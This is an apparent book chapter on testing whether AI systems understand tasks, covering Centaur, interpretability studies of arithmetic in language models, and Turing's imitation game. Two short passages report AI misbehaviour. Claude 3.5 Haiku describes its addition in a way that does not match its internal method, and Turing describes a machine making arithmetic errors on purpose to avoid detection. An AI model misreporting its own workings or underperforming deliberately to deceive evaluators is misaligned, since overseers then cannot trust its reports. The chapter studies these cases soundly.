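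Guidance can only strengthen a connection that the model has already learned between the instruction and the objects. With guidance, the arm never reached the moved barbecue sauce, salad dressing or ketchup in 50 episodes each. A retrained version of π0.5, called RSS, reached the barbecue sauce and the salad dressing in 98% of episodes, but not the ketchup. When Zhang and colleagues applied the guidance to π0, the arm reached the object in 6 of 500 episodes and never completed the task.

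Distance also limits what guidance can do. In a set of LIBERO-Goal scenes with the object more than 30 cm from its usual place, π0.5 with guidance reached the object in half of the attempts and completed the task in 13%. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the network's own grounding signal with a push towards the object's true position, the arm reached the object in 81% of attempts but completed the task in only 18%. At that distance, most of the remaining failures therefore came after the arm had reached the right object.

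## Centaur, a model that predicts human choices without being told the task

Centaur is a language model that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments. Like the robot arms, it receives written instructions but can often do fairly well without them. It can rely on the participant's earlier choices instead, much as the arms could rely on the camera image.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, presented Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. They started with Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model with 70 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on Psych-101, a collection of more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people made in 160 experiments.

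The researchers rewrote every experiment as text. Each text covers one participant's whole session, starting with the instructions and then recording what the participant saw, which key they pressed and what happened next. In one experiment, participants choose between two slot machines and win or lose points. In another, they pick the odd one out of three objects. Fine-tuning trained the model to predict only the participants' responses, not the rest of the text.

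### Measuring the fit

Before each choice, Centaur assigns a probability to every key the participant might press. The researchers score these predictions by *negative log-likelihood* (NLL), which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the key the participant actually pressed, averaged over all choices. A lower score is better, and a model that was always certain and always right would score 0.

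Suppose a participant makes three choices, to which the model had given probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9. The NLL is

(−ln 0.8 − ln 0.5 − ln 0.9) / 3 = (0.22 + 0.69 + 0.11) / 3 = 0.34

Guessing between two keys gives an NLL of 0.69. Confident mistakes raise the NLL sharply. If the model had given the last choice a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.9, its NLL would be 1.07, which is worse than guessing.

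### New people and new experiments

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. They compared it with ordinary Llama and with specialised models from psychology, such as equations for how people revise their estimate of a slot machine's payout after each reward. They also tested Centaur on experiments that were not in Psych-101.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
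|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot-machine task with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

An NLL of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave a probability of 0.64 to the key the participant pressed, compared with 0.57 for the specialised models. Centaur beat these models in all but one experiment. The new cover story replaced spaceships with magic carpets. In the task with a third option, the specialised model did little better than guessing, which would give an NLL of 1.10, but the researchers had fitted it to a task with two options. Psych-101 contained no studies of logical reasoning. Centaur also predicted choices better than Llama in six further experiments, including moral dilemmas and economic games, though in one of them the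 difference could easily have been due to chance.

The researchers also ran Centaur by itself, feeding its own choices back to it instead of a participant's. In a slot-machine task, it earned about as many points as people do and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. Russ Poldrack, a cognitive scientist who reviewed the paper for Nature, said in the New York Times article *Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind, Warts and All* that Centaur does these tasks "in a way that's just like a human subject".

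### Three claims

Poldrack's remark could mean several things, and they need different evidence.

The most modest claim is that Centaur predicts people's choices. Testing this claim requires only new data from people, and it doesn't matter how Centaur arrives at its predictions.

A stronger claim is that Centaur understands the task, at least in the sense that its predictions depend on what the instructions and options mean. To test this, researchers have to change the meaning and see whether the predictions change to match.

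The strongest claim is that similar processes produce Centaur's choices and people's. This claim requires evidence about those processes as well as a good fit to people's choices.

### What past choices reveal

Here is an invented participant who presses one of two keys, J or I, twelve times:

J J J J I I I I I J J J

A simple rule predicts this sequence fairly well. It gives each key a probability of 0.5 on the first choice, and after that gives a probability of 0.8 to whichever key the participant pressed last. The participant repeats the previous choice nine times and switches twice, so the NLL is

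(0.69 + 9 × 0.22 + 2 × 1.61) / 12 ≈ 0.49

This is much better than the 0.69 from guessing, although the rule contains no information about what the keys do. They might stand for slot machines, trees or lottery tickets. The participant may have had good reasons for each choice, perhaps staying with J while it paid well and leaving when it stopped. Such reasons would make the choices easier for the rule to predict, even though the rule doesn't represent them.

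A flexible model can do better still, because it can learn from the record how a particular person behaves. If someone else alternates between J and I, the model can start to predict alternation after a few choices. The specialised models were less able to adapt, because Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to all the participants in the training data. A model that included a tendency to repeat choices would therefore assume it was equally strong in everyone. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that this puts the specialised models at a disadvantage, since psychologists usually fit them to each person separately.

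Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that much of Centaur's advantage comes from such regularities in a person's successive choices. Centaur beat specialised models even when Xie and Zhu gave it no psychological task. In other tasks, it did worse than those models once the researchers removed the history of choices.

Binz and colleagues had reported something similar. For two experiments, one on gambles and one on choosing between money now and more money later, they estimated the best score any model could get if each choice depended only on the question in front of the participant. Centaur scored substantially better than that. They explained that it was using patterns across a person's choices. When they had it predict each choice independently, it only matched the specialised models. In these two experiments, Centaur's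 advantage seems to have come from seeing each participant's earlier choices.

People do repeat themselves, so a model that captures such regularities has captured something about human behaviour. Using the history is a legitimate way to predict choices. It becomes piggy-backing when someone takes the predictions as evidence that Centaur understands the task.

### Taking away the instructions

*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) tested this directly on the four tasks where Centaur had fitted human behaviour best. In one, a gardening task, participants learn which trees grow well in which garden. The instructions give the aim and the keys for accepting and rejecting a tree. The text for each trial then describes the tree and gives the key the participant pressed, the points they got and the points they would have got by pressing the other key.

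Liu and Ding altered this text in three ways. They removed the instructions, kept only the participant's choices, or replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J at every choice, whatever came before or after.

| What Centaur received | Compared with the specialised models | Compared with Centaur on the full text |
|---|---|---|
| Trial-by-trial text without instructions | Better on all four tasks | Worse on all four |
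| Order to output J, then the trial-by-trial text | Better on all four tasks | Worse on all four |
| The participant's choices only | Better on two tasks | Worse on all four |

Centaur also beat ordinary Llama on two of the four tasks when it was given no instructions or the misleading order. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

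The condition with only the choices is the clearest of the three. It is a partial-input test (see "Medical image models that succeed without reading the disease"), because a string of Js and Is doesn't indicate whether the participant was planting trees or playing slot machines. Centaur still beat the specialised models on two tasks in this condition, so beating them on those tasks is poor evidence that a model understands what the participant was doing. Liu and Ding also expected a model that understood the task to fall to about chance here, but that seems too strict, because a model that understood the task perfectly could still beat chance by using a participant's tendency to repeat choices.

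Removing only the instructions tells us less about whether Centaur understands the task, because the remaining text still describes the trees, the choices and the points, and a reader could work out most of the task from a few trials. Centaur may have done the same, in which case its success without instructions would be a sign of understanding.

### An order to press J

The misleading instruction has attracted the most attention. The Live Science article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* describes it as "Please choose option A" and reports that Centaur kept choosing the correct answers. But the published instruction was to output J, and Centaur was scored on how well it predicted what participants had done, including their mistakes, not on whether its answers were correct.

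According to Liu and Ding, a model that followed the instruction would always output J, so its predictions would fit human behaviour badly. But Centaur was trained for a different task, predicting another person's choices, which affects what the test can show. In a separate criticism of Centaur, *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) likewise argues that the model reads a story about someone taking part in an experiment and predicts how the story continues, rather than taking part itself.

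A human forecaster in the same position could understand the instruction and still produce results much like Centaur's. After reading that the participant must always press J, she might give J a probability of 0.95 on the first choice. If the participant pressed I, and pressed it again two trials later, she could conclude that this participant was ignoring the instruction or had never received it, and go back to predicting from the record of earlier choices. Over a hundred choices, her early mistakes would barely affect her average score.

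The average fit therefore cannot distinguish a model that fails to understand the order from one that understands it but predicts, from the participant's earlier choices, that the participant will not obey. The first prediction would be more informative, because there are no earlier choices to contradict the order. An even better test would give two groups of real participants the same options but tell one group to collect points and the other to avoid them. If Centaur's predictions for the two groups differed in the way the groups' choices did, particularly on the first few trials, it would be hard to argue that the model ignores the instructions.

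Centaur fit best with the full text on all four tasks, so leaving material out had some effect. Liu and Ding accept that the model is sensitive to context but suggest that the full text may help because it resembles the training data. Their results do not show whether the better fit comes from this resemblance or from understanding.

### Letting Centaur make the choices

Another way to remove a participant's history is to let the model produce its own. Namazova and colleagues illustrate the difference this makes with two slot machines. One pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after 50 trials these rates swap. A person notices after several disappointing trials and changes machine. A rule that usually repeats the last choice will predict this person well, missing little more than the switch. But the rule ignores rewards, so when it makes its own choices, the swap does not affect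 them.

Centaur showed a milder form of the same problem. It predicted the choices in this task better than ordinary Llama did, but when it played by itself it adapted less to the swap, and in some runs it never adapted. A simulated learner, rather than people, made the choices to be predicted, so this tests whether Centaur can respond to rewards more than whether it resembles humans.

The researchers did use human data for the *horizon task*, a slot-machine task from Centaur's training. People explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Centaur predicted their choices about as well as a specialised model did, but its choices did not show this effect when it played the task itself. Binz and colleagues had used the same task to show that Centaur plays like a person, but they compared total points and a general measure of exploration. Those averages can match even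 when the effect the task was designed to detect is missing, so both results can be correct.

Centaur also did badly on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not part of its training. Participants must discover a rule for sorting cards and notice when it changes. A specialised model predicted people's choices better than Centaur. When Centaur made the choices itself, it made many more errors than people, both by sticking to old rules and by abandoning correct ones.

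### What the critics have not explained

Chris Burr, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute who took no part in either study, told Live Science that Liu and Ding had not refuted the research programme behind Centaur. They manipulated only four tasks, and Centaur still did best with the context intact. But he thought they had done enough to "shift the burden of proof". Liu and Ding also did not address Centaur's success in new experiments, which is the best evidence that it has learned more than tricks for familiar ones.

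Some of that success is less impressive than it looks. A model that predicts from past choices would still work if magic carpets replaced spaceships, because people's tendency to repeat themselves need not depend on the story. It would also still work with a third slot machine. Success on logical reasoning and moral dilemmas is harder to explain this way, since each question is different and the previous answer should be of little use in predicting the next. Researchers could repeat Liu and Ding's manipulations on these experiments to find out how much the history of choices contributes.

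Newer data are mixed. In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) collected choices from 591 people on 12 tasks and compared Centaur with two general language models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, that had no training on human choices. Centaur predicted choices better on slot-machine tasks, with an NLL of 0.86 against 0.93 and 0.92 for the others. It did worse on tasks about risk and delay, with 1.07 against 1.03 for both. It was also slightly worse than both at predicting how people sort things into categories and estimate values. Its training seems to have helped most where people make a long series of similar choices with feedback, as one would expect if much of what it learned concerned such series.

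Centaur's creators did not respond to Live Science's questions about Liu and Ding's findings. The nearest thing to a reply is *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), by Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, a group that includes three of Centaur's creators and one researcher who had joined Namazova in criticising the model. The group accepts that Centaur differs from people in some ways, but argues that it can still help psychologists find good theories.

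Jagadish and colleagues' system, AutoCog, uses language-model agents to invent theories, design experiments that could distinguish between them, and revise whichever theory does worse. Centaur took the place of the participants. In each experiment it chose between two products with up to five ratings of differing reliability. After 25 rounds, the researchers tested the two surviving theories on ten experiments with real people. The theories' mean squared errors were 0.021 and 0.034, compared with 0.110 and 0.161 for the two textbook theories the system had started from.

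This is some evidence that Centaur responds to the content of a task. The trials were independent and gave no feedback, so a habit of repeating past choices could hardly have produced useful theories about how people weigh ratings. However, Centaur had been trained on a simpler version of this task, and a good deal of the success may have come from what the agents already knew about psychology. Running the same search with ordinary Llama as the participant would show how much of the success was due to Centaur.

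### A similar fit without the training

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, question the claim that Centaur works as people do. They used the *two-step task*, the one with spaceships or magic carpets. In the spaceship version, the participant first chooses a spaceship, which usually flies to one planet but sometimes to another, and then makes a second choice there that may win treasure. The chances of winning treasure drift over time. Some people repeat a first choice that led to treasure, while others plan by considering which planet each spaceship usually reaches.

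Da Pelo and colleagues gave five general language models a file about the task's rewards to consult, but did not train them on human choices. The models' NLLs ranged from 0.54 for Llama 4 Maverick to 0.58 for DeepSeek-R1. The published figures are 0.51 for Centaur, 0.61 for the specialised model and 0.63 for the older Llama. On this evidence, a general model with some information about the task predicts human choices nearly as well as Centaur.

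The comparison is weak, though. Da Pelo and colleagues could not obtain the models' probabilities, so they asked for each choice 150 times and counted the answers. But they had set the models to give their most likely answer every time, so the counts reflect leftover randomness in the service more than the models' uncertainty. The researchers warn against comparing the figures directly.

In a control experiment, the researchers removed the reward information for the current trial from the file. The NLL rose to 0.669 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.688 for GPT-5.1, close to the 0.693 from guessing. Nearly all of the fit had therefore come from that information. Centaur receives the reward for a trial only after predicting the choice, so the other models may have had information that it lacked.

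### The ascription fallacy

Da Pelo and colleagues' main argument, which does not depend on those figures, is that Centaur's creators commit the *ascription fallacy*. This means inferring from a machine's human-like behaviour that it has human-like processes, then explaining its behaviour with the theory that explains ours. Planes and birds both fly, but a theory of flapping wings does not explain how a plane flies. Centaur's training rewarded it for matching human choices by any means, so a close match was to be expected whether or not those means resembled ours.

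Binz and colleagues are more careful than this suggests in one respect, since they say that turning Centaur into a theory of cognition is future work. But they do call it a model of human cognition, and they offer two kinds of evidence besides choices.

Response times are offered as evidence that Centaur and people use similar processes. People take longer over uncertain choices, and Centaur's uncertainty predicted their response times better than Llama's or the specialised models' did. Da Pelo and colleagues reply that this uncertainty comes from the same probabilities that Centaur learned to match to human choices. If it predicts well which choices people disagree on, it will also tend to predict which ones slow them down. This seems right, so the response times add little to the case for similar processes.

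The other is brain activity. Binz and colleagues predicted brain scans of people doing the two-step task more accurately from Centaur's internal states than from Llama's. Centaur's predictions were most accurate in the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand that participants used to press the keys. The researchers suggest that Centaur's skill at predicting choices may explain the result. If so, the scans partly confirm what was already known, that Centaur can predict which key a person will press.

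Da Pelo and colleagues also score Centaur's resemblance to human cognition. On the two-step task it gets 0.96 out of 1 for matching behaviour but only 0.17 for matching structure. The structural score depends on which features the scorer requires. These include a memory limited to a few items, which Centaur clearly lacks, and a mechanism for planning with the probabilities of reaching each planet. They mark the planning mechanism as absent because the architecture has no explicit component for it, but a network can develop such a mechanism during training. Finding out whether Centaur did would require looking inside the network and intervening on it, as Zhang and colleagues did with the robot-control model π0.5.

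It is reasonable to demand human-like structure from Centaur because the claim is about how people do a task. The demand would be unreasonable if the question were only whether a machine can do the task (see "Language models that add by an unfamiliar procedure"). *Centaur: A model without a theory* adds that Centaur lacks even the most basic limits of human cognition and behaves in wildly implausible ways when researchers make simple changes to an experiment. Such changes are a better test than more data of the familiar kind. For example, people plan less in the two-step task when something else occupies their working memory. If Centaur also planned less under those conditions, without having learned this from earlier experiments, that would be some evidence of a shared limitation. It would be stronger evidence if blocking the part of the network that holds the relevant information changed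 Centaur's choices in the same way that people's choices change.

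## Language models that add by an unfamiliar procedure

A pocket calculator, unlike Centaur, does not have to work as people do. It adds correctly with circuits that resemble nothing in a brain. Language models are a harder case because they acquired their method of adding in training, without anyone choosing it, and it might be a shortcut.

Bie, Dick and colleagues point out in *AI-rithmetic* (2026) that language models have won medals in international mathematics competitions and found new lemmas, and that mathematicians use them to solve open problems. The remaining questions are how the models succeed and how widely each method works. Addition is a good case to study because every sum has one right answer and researchers have looked closely at how several networks add. The methods they found differ from the one that schools teach.

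### Adding by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained small networks to take two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. This is like adding hours on a clock, where five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock, but with 113 hours on the dial. Their main network saw 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs in training and eventually answered nearly all the others correctly.

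The network represents each number as an angle on a dial with 113 equal steps. Each step is about 3.186 degrees, so 70 is at 223.0 degrees and 60 is at 191.2 degrees. These angles add up to 414.2 degrees, which is a full turn plus 54.2 degrees, or 17 steps. This is correct because 70 + 60 = 130 and 130 − 113 = 17.

The network stores each angle as a sine and a cosine and combines them with two standard formulas:

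cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The right answer, 17, scores 1 because the angle is zero. But 18 would score 0.998 on this dial, so a slight inaccuracy could make it score highest. The network instead uses five faster dials, on which each step is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times as large, and adds up the scores. If the five dials count equally, 17 scores 5 and 18 scores about −2.

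Nanda and colleagues tested this account by deleting parts of the network's activity. Deleting any one of the five dials from the output made the predictions clearly worse, but keeping all five and deleting everything else from the output made them better. When they removed the ten components through which the dials reach the output, the network's loss, a measure like Centaur's NLL, rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 expected from guessing among the 113 answers.

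Turning a 113-step dial is the same operation as adding two numbers and taking the remainder after dividing by 113. Rotation is therefore an unfamiliar way to add but not a shortcut, because it gives the right answer for every pair, including pairs that were not in the training data.

Other networks may solve the same task differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts earlier work in which changing the training settings led to a qualitatively different mechanism. Language models trained on ordinary text seem to use rotation too. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models place numbers along a helix and add them by a similar method. They compare the helix to decimal notation, in which the last digit also cycles, returning to 0 every ten steps.

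### Adding by many narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied four language models, mainly Llama 3 8B, on problems such as 226 − 68. Llama 3 8B receives each of these numbers as a single token, not as separate digits.

One neuron in the model is active for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the answers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. Each neuron's rule slightly favours many answers, and the right answer wins because the most rules support it. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". The table shows how it could work for 226 − 68 = 158. The first rule is the 150–180 neuron's, and the other two are invented.

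| Rule | 148 | 153 | 158 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result is between 150 and 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Result is between 140 and 160 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Result ends in 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

To find the neurons that mattered, the researchers ran the model on one problem and replaced part of its activity with activity from another problem, such as 21 + 17. If that part was important, the answer to the first problem, 158, became less likely and the answer to the second, 38, became more likely. About 200 neurons in each later layer, or 1.5% of the layer's neurons, were enough to produce the answers. The researchers could match 91% of these neurons to a recognisable rule.

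They then switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy, initially about 95%, fell by an average of 29 percentage points on problems to which the rule applied, and by less on other problems. If several rules support each answer, removing one should lower accuracy only partially. Switching off neurons from many of the rules that applied to a problem lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number from rules that did not apply.

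The problems the model got wrong had more relevant neurons, on average, than those it got right, so a lack of rules does not explain its mistakes. But the neurons' combined support for the correct answer was slightly weaker on the problems it got wrong.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorised answers. But heuristics and algorithms are less distinct than this suggests, because narrow rules can combine to give exact answers. For example, the remainders after dividing by 7, 11 and 13 together identify any whole number from 0 to 1,000. A network with a reliable rule for each remainder would have a complete method for answers in that range, even though no single rule could add.

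### An estimate and a last digit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They trained a second network to imitate the model's internal activity using *features*, units that are easier to interpret than neurons, and tracked how one feature influenced another.

The model works on the sum along separate paths. One path is approximate, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. Another path handles only the last digits, 6 and 9, and a feature that works like an entry in an addition table indicates that the answer ends in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, so 95 best fits both results.

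In this simplified form, the procedure never carries a 1. It gives the right answer whenever the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. If the estimate had been 89, the procedure would have given 85, the nearest number ending in 5. A model that adds this way should therefore sometimes get the last digit right but the total wrong by 10.

Anthropic's researchers checked the two paths by altering the model's activity. When they reversed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98. The answer was still in the nineties, but it now ended in 8, as 9 + 9 does. By the same reasoning, reversing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The two paths seem to be real, but they are only part of the mechanism.

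The feature for 6 + 9 is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year of volume 36 should be 1959 + 36, or 1995, and the model predicts that year. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Similar features also help compute intermediate results, such as the 9 in (4 + 5) × 3. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about concepts that run in cycles. A component that works in such varied settings is unlikely to depend on the format of an arithmetic question.

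For this procedure to add two-digit numbers, an estimate accurate to 2.5% is good enough, because the sum is never more than 198. For a sum near a million, the estimate would have to be accurate to 0.0005%. A model that adds long numbers must therefore do something else as well, perhaps handling a few digits at a time.

### The model's own account

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method, saying it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. But when they traced the sum in that same conversation, they again found the features for the estimate and the last digit.

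According to the researchers, the model learned to calculate in one way and to explain calculation in another. Its explanations imitate the ones people write, which describe carrying. The model would therefore probably have described carrying whether or not it had carried, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. An explanation would be better evidence if it changed when researchers changed the method inside the model.

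A model can use working that it writes before it answers. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers gave a model written working to continue from on 100 addition problems. The model got 89% of the answers right when given the complete working, but 19% when given only the first two thirds. It therefore used the written steps to reach its answers, though parts of its process may have been left out of them.

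### How far to trust the internal evidence

Experiments on a model's internal activity can also mislead. In one kind of test, researchers look for an internal feature that represents carrying, then change it to see whether the answer changes as expected. When the model adds 27 and 64, for example, removing the carried 1 should change its answer from 91 to 81. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that a feature that passes such a test may work through a spurious pathway, so the expected change in the answer does not prove that the model normally uses that feature to carry.

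Writing a new pattern into a network might produce behaviour that the network would not otherwise show. Zhang and colleagues' experiment on the robot-control model π0.5 was less open to this problem because it cut connections instead. Negative results are ambiguous as well. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* describes two attempts to alter carrying by intervening inside the model. They did not support a simple account of how carrying works, but the paper warns that the model might still contain the information.

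Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they sorted neurons into categories that made sense to people. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) notes that heuristics and exact computation may coexist in the same model, so finding one procedure does not rule out another.

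### Whether the method has to be human

Millière and Rathkopf use the term *mechanistic chauvinism* for the assumption that a model's solution cannot be general if it differs substantially from ours. They judge competence by how general and flexible a procedure is, and use addition as an example. A model that had memorised a huge table of sums would not be competent, because it could not handle new ones, but a model that had learned a general procedure could be, even if no person had ever added that way.

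One objection is that human cognition is the only suitable standard for language models, because people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and the models learned from human writing. A reply is that research has to start from human abilities, but a system doesn't have to resemble us to have an ability. If addition were defined partly by how a brain does it, a computer would be unable to add by definition, and no experiment could test whether it can.

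This seems right, and it makes the three procedures easier to judge. Rotation is equivalent to addition for every number that Nanda and colleagues' network can receive. Combining an estimate of the sum with its last digit is a sound way to add small numbers. Only the bag of heuristics is doubtful, because its generality depends on how well its rules cover the range of numbers.

Another doubt is whether a collection of heuristics could explain robust success at all. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that memorisation and table look-up cannot account for some of what language models do, and that internal representations can. If a squirrel reaches a bird feeder from many starting points, one could explain each route separately, but it is more informative to say that the squirrel represents where the feeder is. Likewise, if each rule covered only a few sums,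 success on thousands of sums would be a coincidence that needed explaining.

Yetman's argument is convincing against a list of stored answers, but less convincing against the rules that Nikankin and colleagues found. On Yetman's account, an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can use the information, and this use enables robust behaviour and plays a causal role in it. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 arguably meets these conditions, since it carries information about the size of the answer and helps produce it. The model could then succeed because it represents several properties of the answer that together are usually enough to identify it.

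### Failures caused by the test

A system may have a general capacity and still fail a particular test of it. Millière and Rathkopf discuss puzzles that require applying a change in one string of letters to another string. Models did as well as people when the alphabet was in its normal order but worse when it was shuffled. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without a program to help. People also have to count, but this demand, which is separate from reasoning by analogy, hinders them less.

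Time to calculate is another such factor. A model that has to answer immediately can do only limited computation, but it may solve the same problem if it can write out intermediate steps, much as a student may need pen and paper. Its failure to solve a problem immediately is therefore weak evidence about whether it can solve it step by step.

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deflating Deflationism* that a failure counts against a capacity only if the absence of that capacity is the best explanation for the failure. Language models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", for example, but they may receive the word as the three tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", in which case the trouble is more like poor eyesight than poor counting. Similarly, when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two" without noticing that it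 was Noah's ark, and nobody concludes from this that they are unable to check a question for mistakes.

Grzankowski and colleagues accept that a sufficiently catastrophic pattern of errors would be strong evidence against a capacity, but a single failure score may not reveal the pattern. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) describes small models that failed on numbers beyond their training range for different reasons at different stages. At first they failed because the layout of the numbers was unfamiliar. Later they treated the hundreds digit only as a sign of a carry. After further training, they often got the upper part of the answer right but attached the wrong lower digits.

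### Where the errors fall

A test of generality should measure the range over which a procedure gives correct answers and check whether the errors are the ones expected from that procedure. The four procedures below can all score well on short sums, but they should fail in different ways.

| Procedure | Where it should work | Errors to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised sums | Sums in the training data | New sums wrong, however easy |
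| Estimate and last digit | Sums small enough to estimate within 5 | Wrong by 10, with the last digit right |
| Many narrow rules | Numbers the rules cover well | Answers that satisfy most of the rules |
| Column addition with slips | Any length, with gradually falling accuracy | A digit wrong by 1 after a mistake in carrying |

Bie and colleagues asked leading models of 2025 to add pairs of numbers of every length from 1 to 100 digits, with 100 problems at each length, and to write only the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer. Two kinds of mistake accounted for 92.4% of the errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 87.9% of those by Claude Opus 4.1 and 62.9% of those by GPT-5. In one, the model added the numbers as if one had been shifted sideways. In the other, which Bie and colleagues call a close carry error, the model carried a 1 from a column that added up to 9, or failed to carry from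 one that added up to 10.

About one column in five is a close carry. If a model gets each of these wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of getting a sum with *n* close carries right is (1 − p)ⁿ. With an error rate of 5%, that is 81% for a typical 20-digit sum, which has four close carries, and 36% for a 100-digit sum, which has 20. Bie and colleagues found that this formula often matched where the first carrying error occurred, though not perfectly. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) suggests a possible reason. It describes carrying in language models as the noisy rounding of a continuous signal. Noise causes the most errors near the point where rounding changes direction, and columns that add up to 9 or 10 are on either side of that point.

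The way models receive numbers partly explains the shifted sums. GPT-5 reads digits in groups of three, with any one or two left over at the end, and it was more accurate when the length was a multiple of three. This resembles the trouble models have had counting the r's in "strawberry". The grouping excuses the failure if the claim is that the model knows how to combine digits, but not if the claim is that it can reliably add the numbers people type.

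Bie and colleagues conclude that the models have not found a reliable implementation of addition. The results support this, but an unreliable procedure can still be general. We would expect errors to cluster at difficult carries if the models used a general procedure with occasional slips, but this pattern would be surprising if they used a memorised table.

A model may also switch procedures as the numbers get longer. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tests a formula for how accuracy should fall with length if the method stays the same. The formula fitted Gemini Flash and DeepSeek but failed completely for Gemini Pro. When the researchers made all three follow a prescribed digit-by-digit method, the formula fitted all of them. Pro may therefore have used different methods at different lengths. If so, we could infer little about its ability at one length from its success at another.

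Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, are more sceptical. They accept that limits such as memory may make a system that follows a rule gradually worse on longer problems. But the models they tested added nearly perfectly up to the longest numbers in their training data, and accuracy collapsed beyond that length. That pattern is much better evidence of a narrow procedure than a gradual decline would be.

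One argument is that no finite set of correct sums can establish that a system has learned to add. It comes from the philosopher Saul Kripke, who imagined an operation called "quus". Quus gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57, and otherwise gives 5. Someone who has only added numbers below 57 has behaved exactly as if "plus" meant quus, and for any larger finite set of sums, another operation of this kind fits.

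The argument is another reason to state the range along with the claim, for example that a model adds numbers of up to 20 digits with a certain accuracy. Looking inside the system can also make some alternatives less likely. A network that computed quus would need some part that treated numbers below 57 differently from the rest, and researchers could search for that part and switch it off.

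## Whether perfect behaviour could ever be enough

Kripke's argument about quus relies on the fact that people can test only a finite number of sums. Philosophers have also considered a system that would respond correctly to everything, including questions nobody asks. They disagree about whether such a system could still lack the intended capacity.

### Turing's test

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden man and a hidden woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Then a machine takes the man's place, and the new question is whether the interrogator guesses wrong as often as before. Turing predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying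 the machine correctly after five minutes. Palminteri and Wu (2026) note in *Beyond computational equivalence* that language models have since fooled people in such tests.

Turing chose conversation because the interrogator can bring up almost any subject. In one of his examples, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764 and, after about 30 seconds, receives the answer 105,621. The correct answer is 105,721. A person would make this mistake by forgetting to carry a 1 into the hundreds column. Turing later explains that a machine playing the game would get some arithmetic wrong on purpose, because perfect accuracy would give it away.

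He also compares the game to an oral examination, which can reveal whether someone understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion". His imaginary examiner asks the writer of a sonnet whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day". The writer replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which does scan, but the writer objects that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. These questions work like a counterfactual test, since each changes one feature of the poem and can't be answered just by reciting it.

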